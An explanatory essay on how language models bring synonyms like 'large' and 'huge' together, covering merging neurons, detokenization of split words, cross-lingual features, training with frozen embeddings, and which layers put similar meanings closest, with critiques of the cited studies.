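A real merging neuron also has to stay inactive for words outside its group. Suppose the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, and the neuron's input weights are the sum of the embeddings of the *n* words in its group. Each word in the group then gives a dot product of about 1. For a word outside the group, the dot product has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about √(*n*/*d*).

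For a group of 20 words in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.07. If the neuron fires only above 0.5, an unrelated word would have to be seven standard deviations from the mean to activate it, which almost never happens. For a group of 200 words, the standard deviation is 0.22, and about 600 of 50,000 unrelated tokens would activate the neuron by chance. So one neuron can merge a few dozen unrelated vectors with few false activations, which is enough for the English adjectives that mean "big".

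But size is only one of many properties that "large" shares with other words, and each property needs one or more neurons of its own. For example, the models that Bochkov (2026) trained for *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* have 24 layers with 8,192 neurons each. That is four neurons for every token in the vocabulary, and those neurons have to do everything else too. Each neuron has 6,144 weights, the same number as three rows of an embedding table for a model of that width.

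If the rows for " large" and " huge" already shared a size direction, the model wouldn't need this neuron. Attention in the first layer could also use that direction, whereas a merging neuron's output is available only after that attention step.

Similar embeddings also let the model learn about one word from the other. When a training example contains "large", gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's input weights by a multiple of the embedding of "large", so the neuron's response to "huge" changes in proportion to the dot product of the two embeddings. If the embeddings are perpendicular, the response doesn't change, and the neuron has to learn about "huge" from text that contains it. After the merging neuron in the example, the dot product between the two words is 9, compared with 10 for "large" with itself, so 90 percent of what a later neuron learns from "large" carries over to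 "huge".

### Putting split words back together

Researchers can test whether real networks merge unrelated inputs by giving a model the same word split into different tokens. A tokeniser usually keeps "cats" whole, but they can feed the model the pieces "ca" and "ts" instead. There is no particular reason for the embedding of "ts" to resemble that of "cats", so if the model treats the two versions alike, its layers must have merged them.

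Researchers call this process detokenization. Attention has to bring information about the earlier pieces to the position of the last one, since the feed-forward part processes each position separately. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes some early evidence, such as neurons that respond to "Libertarian" when the tokeniser splits it into "Libert" and "arian". Models also seem to build a single representation for names like "Beats Music" in their early layers.

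Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied the process more systematically, mostly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers. They first tested whether the model distinguishes real words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that the tokeniser splits into two to four pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. Then they trained a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords using the hidden state at the last piece. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers and reached 89 percent at layer 13. On the second-to-last piece of longer words, its accuracy was only 61 percent, so most of the signal depends on the word being complete.

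Their next experiment bears more directly on synonyms. They took single-token words, split them at random into two to five pieces, and checked which row of the input embedding matrix best matched the hidden state at the last piece. By layer 15, the best match was the row for the whole word in more than 80 percent of cases. For example, when "cats" is split into "ca" and "ts", the hidden state at "ts" moves towards the row for "cats". The embedding rows therefore still help interpret hidden states halfway through the model. With misspelled words, the model recovered the correct word about 40 percent of the time.

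Words like "gargantuan" may be split into pieces and so have no single row in the embedding matrix to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last piece of such words and put it in place of the word in a new prompt that told the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64 percent of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 22.6 percent of the words, no layer's hidden state worked.

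These figures are consistent with attention first collecting a word's tokens and feed-forward neurons then supplying the whole word. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first token. That attention then drops by up to 90 percent. The feed-forward layers start adding vectors that match the whole word a few layers before the hidden state itself matches it.

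To test whether those additions matter, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward updates that matched the whole word, in about 5 percent of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 percent, while deleting the same number of random updates made almost no difference. This test is a little circular, because the same method picked the updates to delete and scored the result. A second test avoids this problem by asking the model to name the capital of a country whose name the researchers had split. It got 88 percent right with no deletions, 74 percent with random deletions and 41 percent without the updates that matched the country.

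### Lookup or blend?

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely. They measured its success by the cosine between the hidden states of the split word and the whole word in the second-to-last layer. Among the fifth of split words with the highest cosines, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the whole word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth.

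They then paired words that share a piece. For instance, " po" plus "or" matches " poor" well (0.91), while " err" plus "or" matches " error" poorly (0.48). Since the second piece is the same, the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first. Replacing the second layer's attention output with the one from the successful word closed 53 percent of the gap in match. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, but replacing the feed-forward output in the same layer closed 53 percent. So attention passes on which piece came before, and the feed-forward part combines it with the current piece.

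The three attention heads (parallel units of attention) that matter most write vectors with an average cosine of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about three standard deviations from zero, so the heads provide a small push toward the embedding and the neurons supply the rest.

Busigin and Pinter also argue that the feed-forward part blends its inputs continuously, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that it looks words up in a table. Their evidence is that when they scaled the feed-forward output up from zero to its normal size, the match rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. I don't think this settles the matter, because scaling a vector that came from a table would also give a smooth curve. Scaling the output changes how much of the vector the model adds, not how the model produced it. Scaling the neurons' inputs would be a better test. The disagreement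 may also be smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors for each word.

Busigin and Pinter found the two-stage process in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models that, like Llama, encode the relative positions of tokens by rotating vectors. It took five to ten layers in older designs such as GPT-2's, which learn a vector for each position.

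Llama 2 doesn't always combine the pieces of a split word correctly. It handles " ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like " advanced", and predicts continuations such as "technology". But after " advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of a new word like "draft" or "diet". The study covers only words that also exist as a single token, so it doesn't show how well the model combines the pieces of words that are always split.

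Early layers routinely give nearly the same hidden state to inputs that start out unrelated. Two versions of one word are an easy case, because keeping them apart has no benefit. "Large" and "huge" have different collocations, so the network probably brings them only partly together. Neither study tested whether "gargantuan", once assembled from its tokens, ends up near "huge".

### "At large" and "by and large"

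The same mechanism can also push apart the representations of one word in two contexts, such as "large" in "a large house" and in "by and large", where the word has nothing to do with size.

Suppose the merging example has two more coordinates. Attention sets the fourth to 1 after the words "by and", and the fifth stands for "on the whole". A neuron in a later layer adds the first and fourth coordinates and subtracts 1. The result is 1 for "large" after "by and", so the neuron fires. It is 0 for "large" in "a large house" and for "huge" after "by and", so the neuron does not fire. If its output weights are (0, 0, −3, 0, 3), the neuron cancels the size component and adds the idiom's meaning in the fifth coordinate.

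| Word and context | Hidden state | Cosine with "large" in "a large house" |
|---|---|---|
| "large" in "a large house" | (1, 0, 3, 0, 0) | 1 |
| "huge" in "a huge house" | (0, 1, 3, 0, 0) | 0.90 |
| "large" in "by and large" | (1, 0, 0, 1, 3) | 0.10 |

The vector for "large" is now much closer to the vector for "huge" than to the one for "large" in another phrase. The neuron works only because the first coordinate still separates "large" from "huge". If their embeddings had been identical, "by and huge" would have activated the neuron too. This is why it can be useful for a network to add a shared component and leave the differences between the words in place.

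"At large" is harder because a next-token model can't use the words that come afterwards. In "she found work at large companies", the tokens up to "large" could also end in the idiom "at large". An earlier word like "suspect" helps, but often the hidden state at "large" has to allow for both readings, and the ambiguity is resolved only at later positions.

None of these experiments used idioms, so it's a guess that models treat "by and large" as a kind of long word. Busigin and Pinter did run a control with ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Replacing the second layer's attention output closed only 6 percent of the gap for these phrases, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure. The early layers also bring in ordinary context, but it changes the hidden state far less than a missing piece of the word does.

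### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Translations test the role of later layers more strictly than English synonyms do. "Small" and French "petit" mean much the same, but each is followed mostly by words in its own language. According to the distributional account, training should therefore do little to make their input embeddings similar. If a model treats them alike anyway, that is probably mostly due to its layers.

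In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, and traced how it arrived at the answer.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, with 30 million "features", to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a word or topic. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph showing which features influenced other features and the output, then grouped features with related meanings by hand.

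The graphs for the three languages were very similar. Early features on the word "small", "petit" or "小" represent its size aspect, as one would expect if the first layers look up a token's properties. In the middle layers, features for antonyms become active at the end of the prompt. Together, the size and antonym features activate features that promote words for "large". Features that respond to the prompt's language also help produce the answer in that language. Of the 27 features in groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

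They then tested the graph by changing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

| Features removed | Features added | What the model then produced |
|---|---|---|
| antonym | synonym, taken from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| size, on the word "small" | temperature, taken from "hot" in an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| the prompt's language | another language | the answer in the other language |

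In the temperature test, which is the most relevant here, the researchers replaced the size features on "petit" and "小" with features from the English word "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in French and Chinese. So the later steps depend on features that are the same whichever word they came from, just as the merging neuron in the toy example responds the same way to "large" and "huge". The same seems to hold for output, where features for "large" in any language promote both "large" and "big" in English.

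The vectors that detect the synonym and antonym features all have positive dot products with one another, even though the features have opposite functions. Similarly, the embeddings of "large" and "small" are not opposite vectors.

The evidence has limits, most of which Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The imitation network copies the original imperfectly. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so the method can't trace how features change where attention goes, which is how the antonym features seem to work. To turn antonyms into synonyms, they had to add the synonym features at six times their natural strength. Although 20 of the 27 features were active in all three languages, only 10 were important enough to appear in all three graphs.

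They didn't compare the embeddings of "small" and "petit" either, so the experiment doesn't show how much merging the layers had to do. A broader comparison suggests it was a lot. When they ran paragraphs and their translations through the model, few features near the input were active in both languages, but many more features in the middle layers were.

Studies of other models support this. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues' *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025) found features for abstract grammatical concepts in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, many of them shared across languages. Removing only the multilingual features reduced a classifier's accuracy on these concepts to nearly chance level in every language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) trained several models on different mixtures of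 languages and reports nearly identical internal representations across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers.

### Training with frozen embeddings

If layers can merge unrelated inputs, a model should be able to learn language even when its input embeddings can't become similar. Researchers have tested this by filling the embedding table with vectors unrelated to meaning and freezing it during training.

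An early result looks like strong evidence against the idea. Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, froze random embeddings in a Turkish–English translation model and in an English language model. The translation model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell only from 24.3 to 22.6. The language model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 37.4 to 118.4. Its loss increased by about 1.15 nats per token, more than when Bogoychev froze its attention or feed-forward layers.

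But these models tie their input and output embeddings, so the output embeddings were random too, and similarity matters more there. Suppose 1,000 tokens are plausible next words, and the final hidden state is the sum of their random output embeddings. By the formula for the merging neuron, in a model with 512 dimensions, each plausible token scores about 1, while the scores of the others have a standard deviation of √(1000/512), or about 1.4, so many implausible tokens would score higher than plausible ones. Trained output embeddings avoid this because plausible words can share directions. In translation, the source sentence narrows the next word to a few candidates, which probably explains why the translation model still worked. The results from Bogoychev's language model are therefore weak evidence about input embeddings.

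In a 2026 study, Bochkov froze only the input embeddings and kept the output matrix trainable. Each embedding is the token's number in 16-digit binary, repeated 128 times to fill 2,048 dimensions. The similarity between the embeddings of "large" and "huge" therefore depends only on their token numbers. Two codes with eight ones each share four of them on average, so unrelated tokens typically have a cosine of about 0.5.

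Merging synonyms is harder for the network if their embeddings are arbitrary binary codes than if they are random vectors. A neuron can single out one code if it has a weight of +1 wherever the code has a 1, −1 wherever it has a 0, and a suitable threshold. But a single neuron generally can't respond to two arbitrary codes and no others, so merging "large" and "huge" usually takes a neuron for each.

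The models with fixed codes still learned. Bochkov trained four of them, each with a variant of the codes, and one model with a learned table, using 100 billion tokens for each model. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the models with fixed codes scored 42.3 to 44.5 percent, and the model with a learned table scored 47.7 percent. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the models with fixed codes scored 51.4 to 53.3 percent, and the model with a learned table scored 57.8 percent. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the gap was only one or two points.

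Doing without learned input embeddings hurts performance roughly as much as halving the training text. Halfway through its training, the model with the learned table already scored 43.4 percent on LAMBADA and 54.2 percent on HellaSwag, about as good as or better than the fixed-code models at the end. The loss may be a little larger than this comparison suggests, since the halfway model hadn't yet benefited from the low learning rates at the end of training. Bochkov trained only one large model of each kind. In a smaller study with three runs per kind, the fixed codes did slightly better than the learned table (a perplexity of 2.36 against 2.44), but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

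An earlier paper, *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (Bochkov, 2025), makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Bochkov froze embeddings derived from pictures of the tokens' letters and reported that this model scored 22.3 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against 11.4 percent for a model with trainable embeddings. MMLU has four answers per question, so guessing would score 25 percent, and neither score is evidence that the model had learned anything useful for the test. The more informative result is that training also worked with pictures of random noise, but took five to ten times as long.

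Freezing the embeddings can hurt performance much more in other designs. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) describes a model that learns to remove noise from the embeddings of a whole text.

| Embeddings, 768 dimensions | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| learned | 28.4 |
| frozen, taken from BERT | 52.7 |
| frozen, random | 69.8 |

With only 16 dimensions, the learned embeddings gave 25.9 and frozen random ones gave 46.5. This model adds noise directly to the embeddings, so their arrangement determines which words it confuses, unlike in a next-token model. The comparison between the two frozen versions is still interesting, because BERT's vectors encode meaning and did better than random ones.

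Learned embeddings can also be better than fixed ones for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) used a task in which no tokens are similar in meaning, and fixed random embeddings still did worse than learned ones when there were too few dimensions for them all to be perpendicular. A language model's learned embeddings also encode spelling and frequency, so we can't tell from Bochkov's gap of three to five points on LAMBADA exactly how much losing the similarity between synonyms hurts performance.

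Similar embeddings should help most with rare words, which have few occurrences to learn from. *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) found that when the test text included rare words, models whose input embeddings started random did considerably worse than those that started from pretrained vectors. "Large" and "huge" are common enough for a network to learn about each separately, so they may be among the words that least need similar embeddings.

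One could measure how much similarity between embeddings helps a model by shuffling the rows of a trained model's embedding matrix among tokens of about the same frequency, freezing the result, and training a new network on top of it. The shuffled matrix would have the same cosines, but between different pairs of tokens. Any difference in performance between this network and one trained on the unshuffled matrix would come from which tokens are close to which, although spelling and grammar would account for part of it.

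## At which layers are words of similar meaning closest?

Words of similar meaning are usually closest somewhere between the first few layers and about three-quarters of the way up, and almost never at the last layer. The exact layer depends on what text the model gets, which position one reads and what counts as similar. In one study of the 32-layer Llama 2, it ranged from layer 6 to layer 28.

### Choosing what to compare

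Hidden states depend on context, so comparing " large" with " huge" inside the network requires choosing an input text. Researchers usually either feed the model the bare word, put it into a template such as "What is the meaning of the word large?", or average its hidden states over many real sentences that contain it.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tried all three on ten models, including GPT OSS 20B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They took 58 properties of words that psychologists have measured, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, and fitted a linear regression from each layer's hidden states to each property. Their score is the share of variance explained, minus the share the same regression explains with shuffled labels. For every property, some context gave a better score than the bare word, and the median score rose by 0.112. Averaging over 50 sentences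 did slightly better than the template, and the bare word did worst.

When the tokeniser splits a word, researchers have to choose which piece's hidden state to use. Llama 3.1 splits "corkscrew" into " c", "orks" and "crew", so the model has received the whole word only at "crew". *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which matches readers' brain activity to hidden states, therefore uses the last piece, while other studies average all the pieces. "Large" and "huge" are each a single token, so they avoid this problem.

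The baseline also needs measuring at each layer. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between the last positions of different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia, with little change from layer to layer. A cosine of 0.8 between "large" and "huge" would therefore be well above average in Llama but about average in Pythia.

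Cosines between hidden states at different positions in one prompt need a higher baseline. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that these cosines rise through the layers of Llama, which makes sense because the positions all draw on the same tokens. It also found that prompts the model predicts badly have hidden states that spread over more dimensions. It would therefore be a mistake to compare "large" and "huge" within one sentence, or in two sentences that differ greatly in how hard they are for the model to predict.

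Swapping the two words in the same sentence fixes the second problem, but the shared context still raises the cosine. One remedy is to put many adjectives *a* into the same slot of a sentence *c*, and subtract their average at each layer:

z(large, c) = h(large, c) − average over *a* of h(a, c)

Here h is the hidden state at the adjective. Averaging z over several sentences gives one vector per word and layer. The cosine between a word's vector and the vector for "huge" then no longer includes what the sentence contributes to every adjective. The studies below use simpler corrections or none.

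### The embedding matrix against the best layer

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison between the embedding matrix and later layers. It covers more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most are next-token models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families, but it also includes encoders such as BERT. The human data come from three psychology studies of the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

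Shani and colleagues represented each item by its input embedding and by its hidden state at every layer in a sentence of the form "This is a robin." They used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are human categories. They then measured how well the clusters matched the categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

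On average, agreement was about 0.45 for the embedding matrix and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe did about as well as the best layers of modern models. On these figures, most of the grouping is already in the input embeddings, and the layers refine it.

In the paper's detailed results, however, no model's embedding matrix scores above 0.29 on any of the three datasets, and Llama 3 8B's stays below 0.04 on all of them. These scores can't average 0.45, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The best layer scores higher than the matrix either way, but if the detailed results are right, the improvement is much larger than the rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

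Typicality is a finer test. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so if a model reflects this, the cosine between "robin" and "bird" should be higher than between "penguin" and "bird". The table gives rank correlations between these cosines and human typicality ratings for the largest dataset (552 items).

| Model | Embedding matrix | Layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
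| word2vec | 0.35 | (no layers) |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Phi 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers which separate categories best are systematically worse at capturing typicality. This is clear for BERT-large, but not for next-token models. Of the 24 next-token models with typicality figures for both the clustering layer and the embedding matrix on this dataset, 13 did better at the clustering layer. With 552 items, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.04, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

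The low correlations matter more than their order. Telling birds from furniture is easy, but asking whether "huge" is nearer to "large" than other size words are is more like the typicality test. Cosines in next-token models seem to separate broad groups much better than they capture fine distinctions. The typicality test is only a rough guide, though, because an item and its category name aren't synonyms.

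The best layer can also change during training. Shani and colleagues ran the clustering test on 57 checkpoints of OLMo 7B. Agreement reached 80 percent of its final level within the first tenth of training, and the layer with the best agreement then moved from 29 down to 23.

### Synonyms against repeated words

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, tested actual synonyms in nine models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have labelled the sense of each word, and made four kinds of pairs:

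- the same word in the same sense
- the same word in different senses, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money
- two synonyms
- two unrelated words

For each pair, the study compared the activations of the feed-forward neurons at the two words, not the hidden states. A layer uses these activations to compute part of what it adds to the hidden state.

In every model, the average cosines followed the order of the list. In Llama 2 70B, the cosine averaged over the layers was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for two synonyms. So a word used in two senses, such as the money "bank" and the river "bank", has more similar representations inside the network, on average, than two synonyms do. Some of this similarity must come from the input, because both uses of "bank" start from the same embedding.

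To follow the balance through the layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the gap between the second and third kinds of pair by the gap between the first and fourth:

R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated)

A value of 1 means that overlap depends only on the word's form, and 0 means that form and meaning matter equally. They also computed R for the raw input embeddings. An embedding doesn't depend on the word's sense, so the first two kinds of pair have practically the same cosine. This means, though they don't point it out, that 1 − R is how far synonyms are along the way from unrelated words to identical ones. R is 0.71 in GPT-2, 0.82 in Llama 2 13B and 0.89 in Pythia 12B, which puts synonyms about 29, 18 and 11 percent of the way. This is one of the few measurements of how close synonyms are in the embedding matrices of next-token models, and it is consistent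 with a real but modest similarity.

In the layers, R falls, though not smoothly.

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R in Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

R falls when synonyms move closer together, but also when the two senses of "bank" move apart, so its low values at layer 10 and at the end don't show that synonyms are closest there. Both changes probably happen in the early layers, and the ratio can't separate them. The words are also all nouns and verbs. The synonyms appear in different sentences, so differences in context lower their cosines.

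### From the current word to the next

Similarity drops near the top of the network because the lower layers deal more with the word the model has just read and the higher layers more with the word to come. *Putting words in context* (2019) found this pattern in language models built from LSTMs, an older design than the transformer.

In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same change in Llama 2. They used the Word in Context test, in which the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They answered "yes" whenever the cosine between the word's two hidden states was above a threshold, which they tuned separately for each layer. People get about 80 percent right, and guessing gets 50.

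With the plain sentences, accuracy was highest at layer 11, at 63.6 percent. The model reads from left to right, so in "the bank of the river" it processes "bank" before it sees "river". Feeding it each sentence twice in a row and taking the word's representation from the second copy, after the model had seen the whole sentence, raised the highest accuracy to 68.1 percent, at layer 8. Both times, accuracy rose through the lower layers and then fell. In BERT-large, which restores hidden words instead of predicting the next one, it peaked at layer 22 of 24.

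In their most informative experiment, they read the hidden state one token earlier, at the "the" before the second "bank". Accuracy there rose steadily with depth. In late layers, the hidden state at "the" contains information about the meaning of the next word, while the hidden state at "bank" is losing information about "bank".

Newer models behave in much the same way. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the final layer was never the best for any property in any model, and that in the next-token models fewer than 1 percent of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) trained decoders to identify, from a reader's brain activity, which word's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B matched the word being read. The decoders did best with hidden states from one or two layers into the model, and their advantage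 shrank almost steadily through the remaining 30. *Does Representation Matter* likewise found intermediate layers more useful than final ones for other tasks.

This is unsurprising given the model's design. Attention in each layer uses the inputs to that layer at earlier positions, so no other position uses the output of the last layer. That output is used only to predict the next token, while the output of a middle layer still has to supply later positions with information about the current word.

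Two words normally have the same final hidden state, taken after the last normalisation step, exactly when they lead to the same prediction. Suppose two positions have final hidden states g₁ and g₂ and give the same probabilities to every next token. Their scores can then differ only by a constant, so u · (g₁ − g₂) is the same number for every output embedding u. If we subtract the average output embedding from each u, the resulting vectors are all at right angles to g₁ − g₂. These vectors normally span the whole space, so g₁ and g₂ must be equal.

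Grouping words by what comes next can bring synonyms together in sentences where they have the same likely continuations, as "large" and "huge" do before "house". It can also separate them. "Intestine" and "-scale" can follow "large" and "small" but rarely follow "huge", so a final layer that groups words this way could put "large" nearer to "small" than to "huge".

Part of speech also affects a word's hidden state more in later layers, according to measurements in *Everyone Was Right* (2026). One would expect this if late layers sort words by what can follow them. The effect should make the hidden states of all adjectives somewhat alike without bringing "large" especially close to "huge".

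### Why published peaks differ

| Study | Model | Text | Similarity to | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2, 32 layers | sentence | human judgments of word sense | 11 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2, 32 layers | sentence twice | human judgments of word sense | 8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2, 32 layers | question about the word, read at its end | human judgments of word sense | 21 |
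| Schiekiera and colleagues | eight next-token models | prompts about the word | the model's own choices | about 30% of the way up |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | eight next-token models | average of 50 sentences | the model's own choices | about 72% of the way up |
| Shani and colleagues | OLMo 7B, 32 layers | "This is a robin." | human categories | 23 |

The Llama 2 rows differ only in the text and the reading position, yet the best layer ranges from 8 to 21. In the third row, Liu and colleagues asked the model what the word meant in the sentence and read the hidden state at the final colon, where the model was about to answer. That position holds a prediction of the word's meaning, so its late peak makes sense. It also had the highest accuracy, at 72.7 percent. Standardising the hidden states to correct for uneven directions also moves the peak. Without it, the best layer was 28 instead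 of 21 for the question, and 6 instead of 11 for plain sentences. This may be why *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) gives the peak as layers 6 to 8.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, provide the best evidence that the method matters, because they changed only the text. They gave each model a noun and 16 others, asked it to choose the two most closely related to the first, and repeated this until each of 5,000 nouns had appeared with all the rest. They counted two nouns as similar if the model made similar choices for them. They then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' hidden states at each layer, after subtracting the layer's average vector from each state.

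With prompts that focus on the word, such as the question about its meaning, the correlation peaked about 30 percent of the way through the layers. With hidden states averaged over 50 web sentences, it peaked at about 72 percent. In a 32-layer model, these peaks would be at about layers 10 and 23. Over the early and middle layers, the average correlation was 0.47 for the prompts and 0.31 for the sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging mixes the senses and topics of many contexts and dilutes information about the word.

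The change of role in the late layers suggests another reason. In "What is the meaning of the word large?", the token after "large" is a question mark, as it would be after any other word in that position. The late layers are computing nearly the same prediction for all 5,000 nouns.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose only four tokens can come next and the output embeddings are the identity matrix. The final hidden state is then the logarithm of the tokens' probabilities, shifted to average zero.

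| | ? | number | house | schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after "large" | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| after "flexible" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The two final states have a cosine of 0.92, although the words are unrelated. In the earlier example without the question mark, the same calculation gave −0.89. Subtracting the layer's average would remove most of the shared part but leave differences between very unlikely tokens, which training does little to make accurate. In real sentences, the next token varies with the word, so late layers still contain differences that reflect meaning. If this explanation is right, a template that leaves the next token open should peak at a later layer than one that forces it.

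OLMo's peak at layer 23 with a template fits this idea loosely, since a sentence that begins "This is a robin" can continue in many ways. But Shani and colleagues also used human categories, while Schiekiera and colleagues used the model's choices, and OLMo 7B is a base model, while the other eight were trained to follow instructions. No experiment separates the effects of these differences.

The pattern also varies by model. Using the same method, Tikhomirova and Wulff found that Qwen3 32B peaks sharply in the middle layers, while RoBERTa-large does almost equally well over much of its depth. With context, large parts of a typical network kept 80 to 90 percent of the best layer's score, so the best layer often leads by only a small margin. Tikhomirova and Wulff also found that word frequency was consistently easiest to read in early layers, and properties such as pleasantness and concreteness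 in later ones. The difference in frequency between "large" and "huge" should therefore be clearest in early layers, before their similarity in meaning peaks.

A model's training objective may matter more than its size. According to the same *Technical Manual*, Skean and colleagues (2025) found that this objective determines whether the best representations are concentrated in the middle of the network or spread more evenly.

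### Size words through the layers

None of these studies follows "large" and "huge" through the layers of a next-token model. Nearly all use nouns or verbs, and only about 19 percent of Tikhomirova and Wulff's words are adjectives.

The closest thing to a layer-by-layer comparison of "large" and "huge" is Garí Soler and Apidianaki's study of BERT. They put five adjectives of size into the same ten sentences. At each layer, they ranked "big", "large", "enormous" and "huge" by cosine similarity to the fifth, "gigantic", assuming that stronger words should be closer to it. They describe the rankings for the scales they plotted, including this one, as stable and reasonable across layers, though not always correct. On the dataset that includes the size scale, the method put 91 percent of pairs in the right order at layer 9 of 12. On the other two datasets, the best layer was 11.

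In BERT, size words keep a sensible arrangement at every layer, and an adjective's strength is clearest near the top. This doesn't carry over to models like Llama, because BERT's task at each position concerns the word at that position, so nothing in its training pushes the upper layers to discard that word. The ranking also gives only the order of the cosines with "gigantic", not the cosine between "large" and "huge".

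In the late layers of a next-token model, the best place to look for similar meanings may be the position just before the word. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* takes a similar approach. Its prompts list descriptions with the words they define and end with a new description, and it compares the vectors from which Llama 3 70B predicts the missing words. With 72 examples in the prompt, similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.776 with the SimLex-999 ratings, compared with 0.464 for fastText's fixed vectors.

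This is by far the strongest agreement with human similarity ratings among the studies here. Part of it could come from the descriptions themselves rather than the model's processing, since definitions of "large" and "huge" are likely to share words such as "size". The method also measures the model's representation of a word it is about to write, which may differ from its representation of a word it has just read. To find where "large" and "huge" are closest when the model reads them, one would have to compare the representations of "large", "huge", "small" and "flexible" at the adjective's own position, at every layer, in sentences where all four fit.
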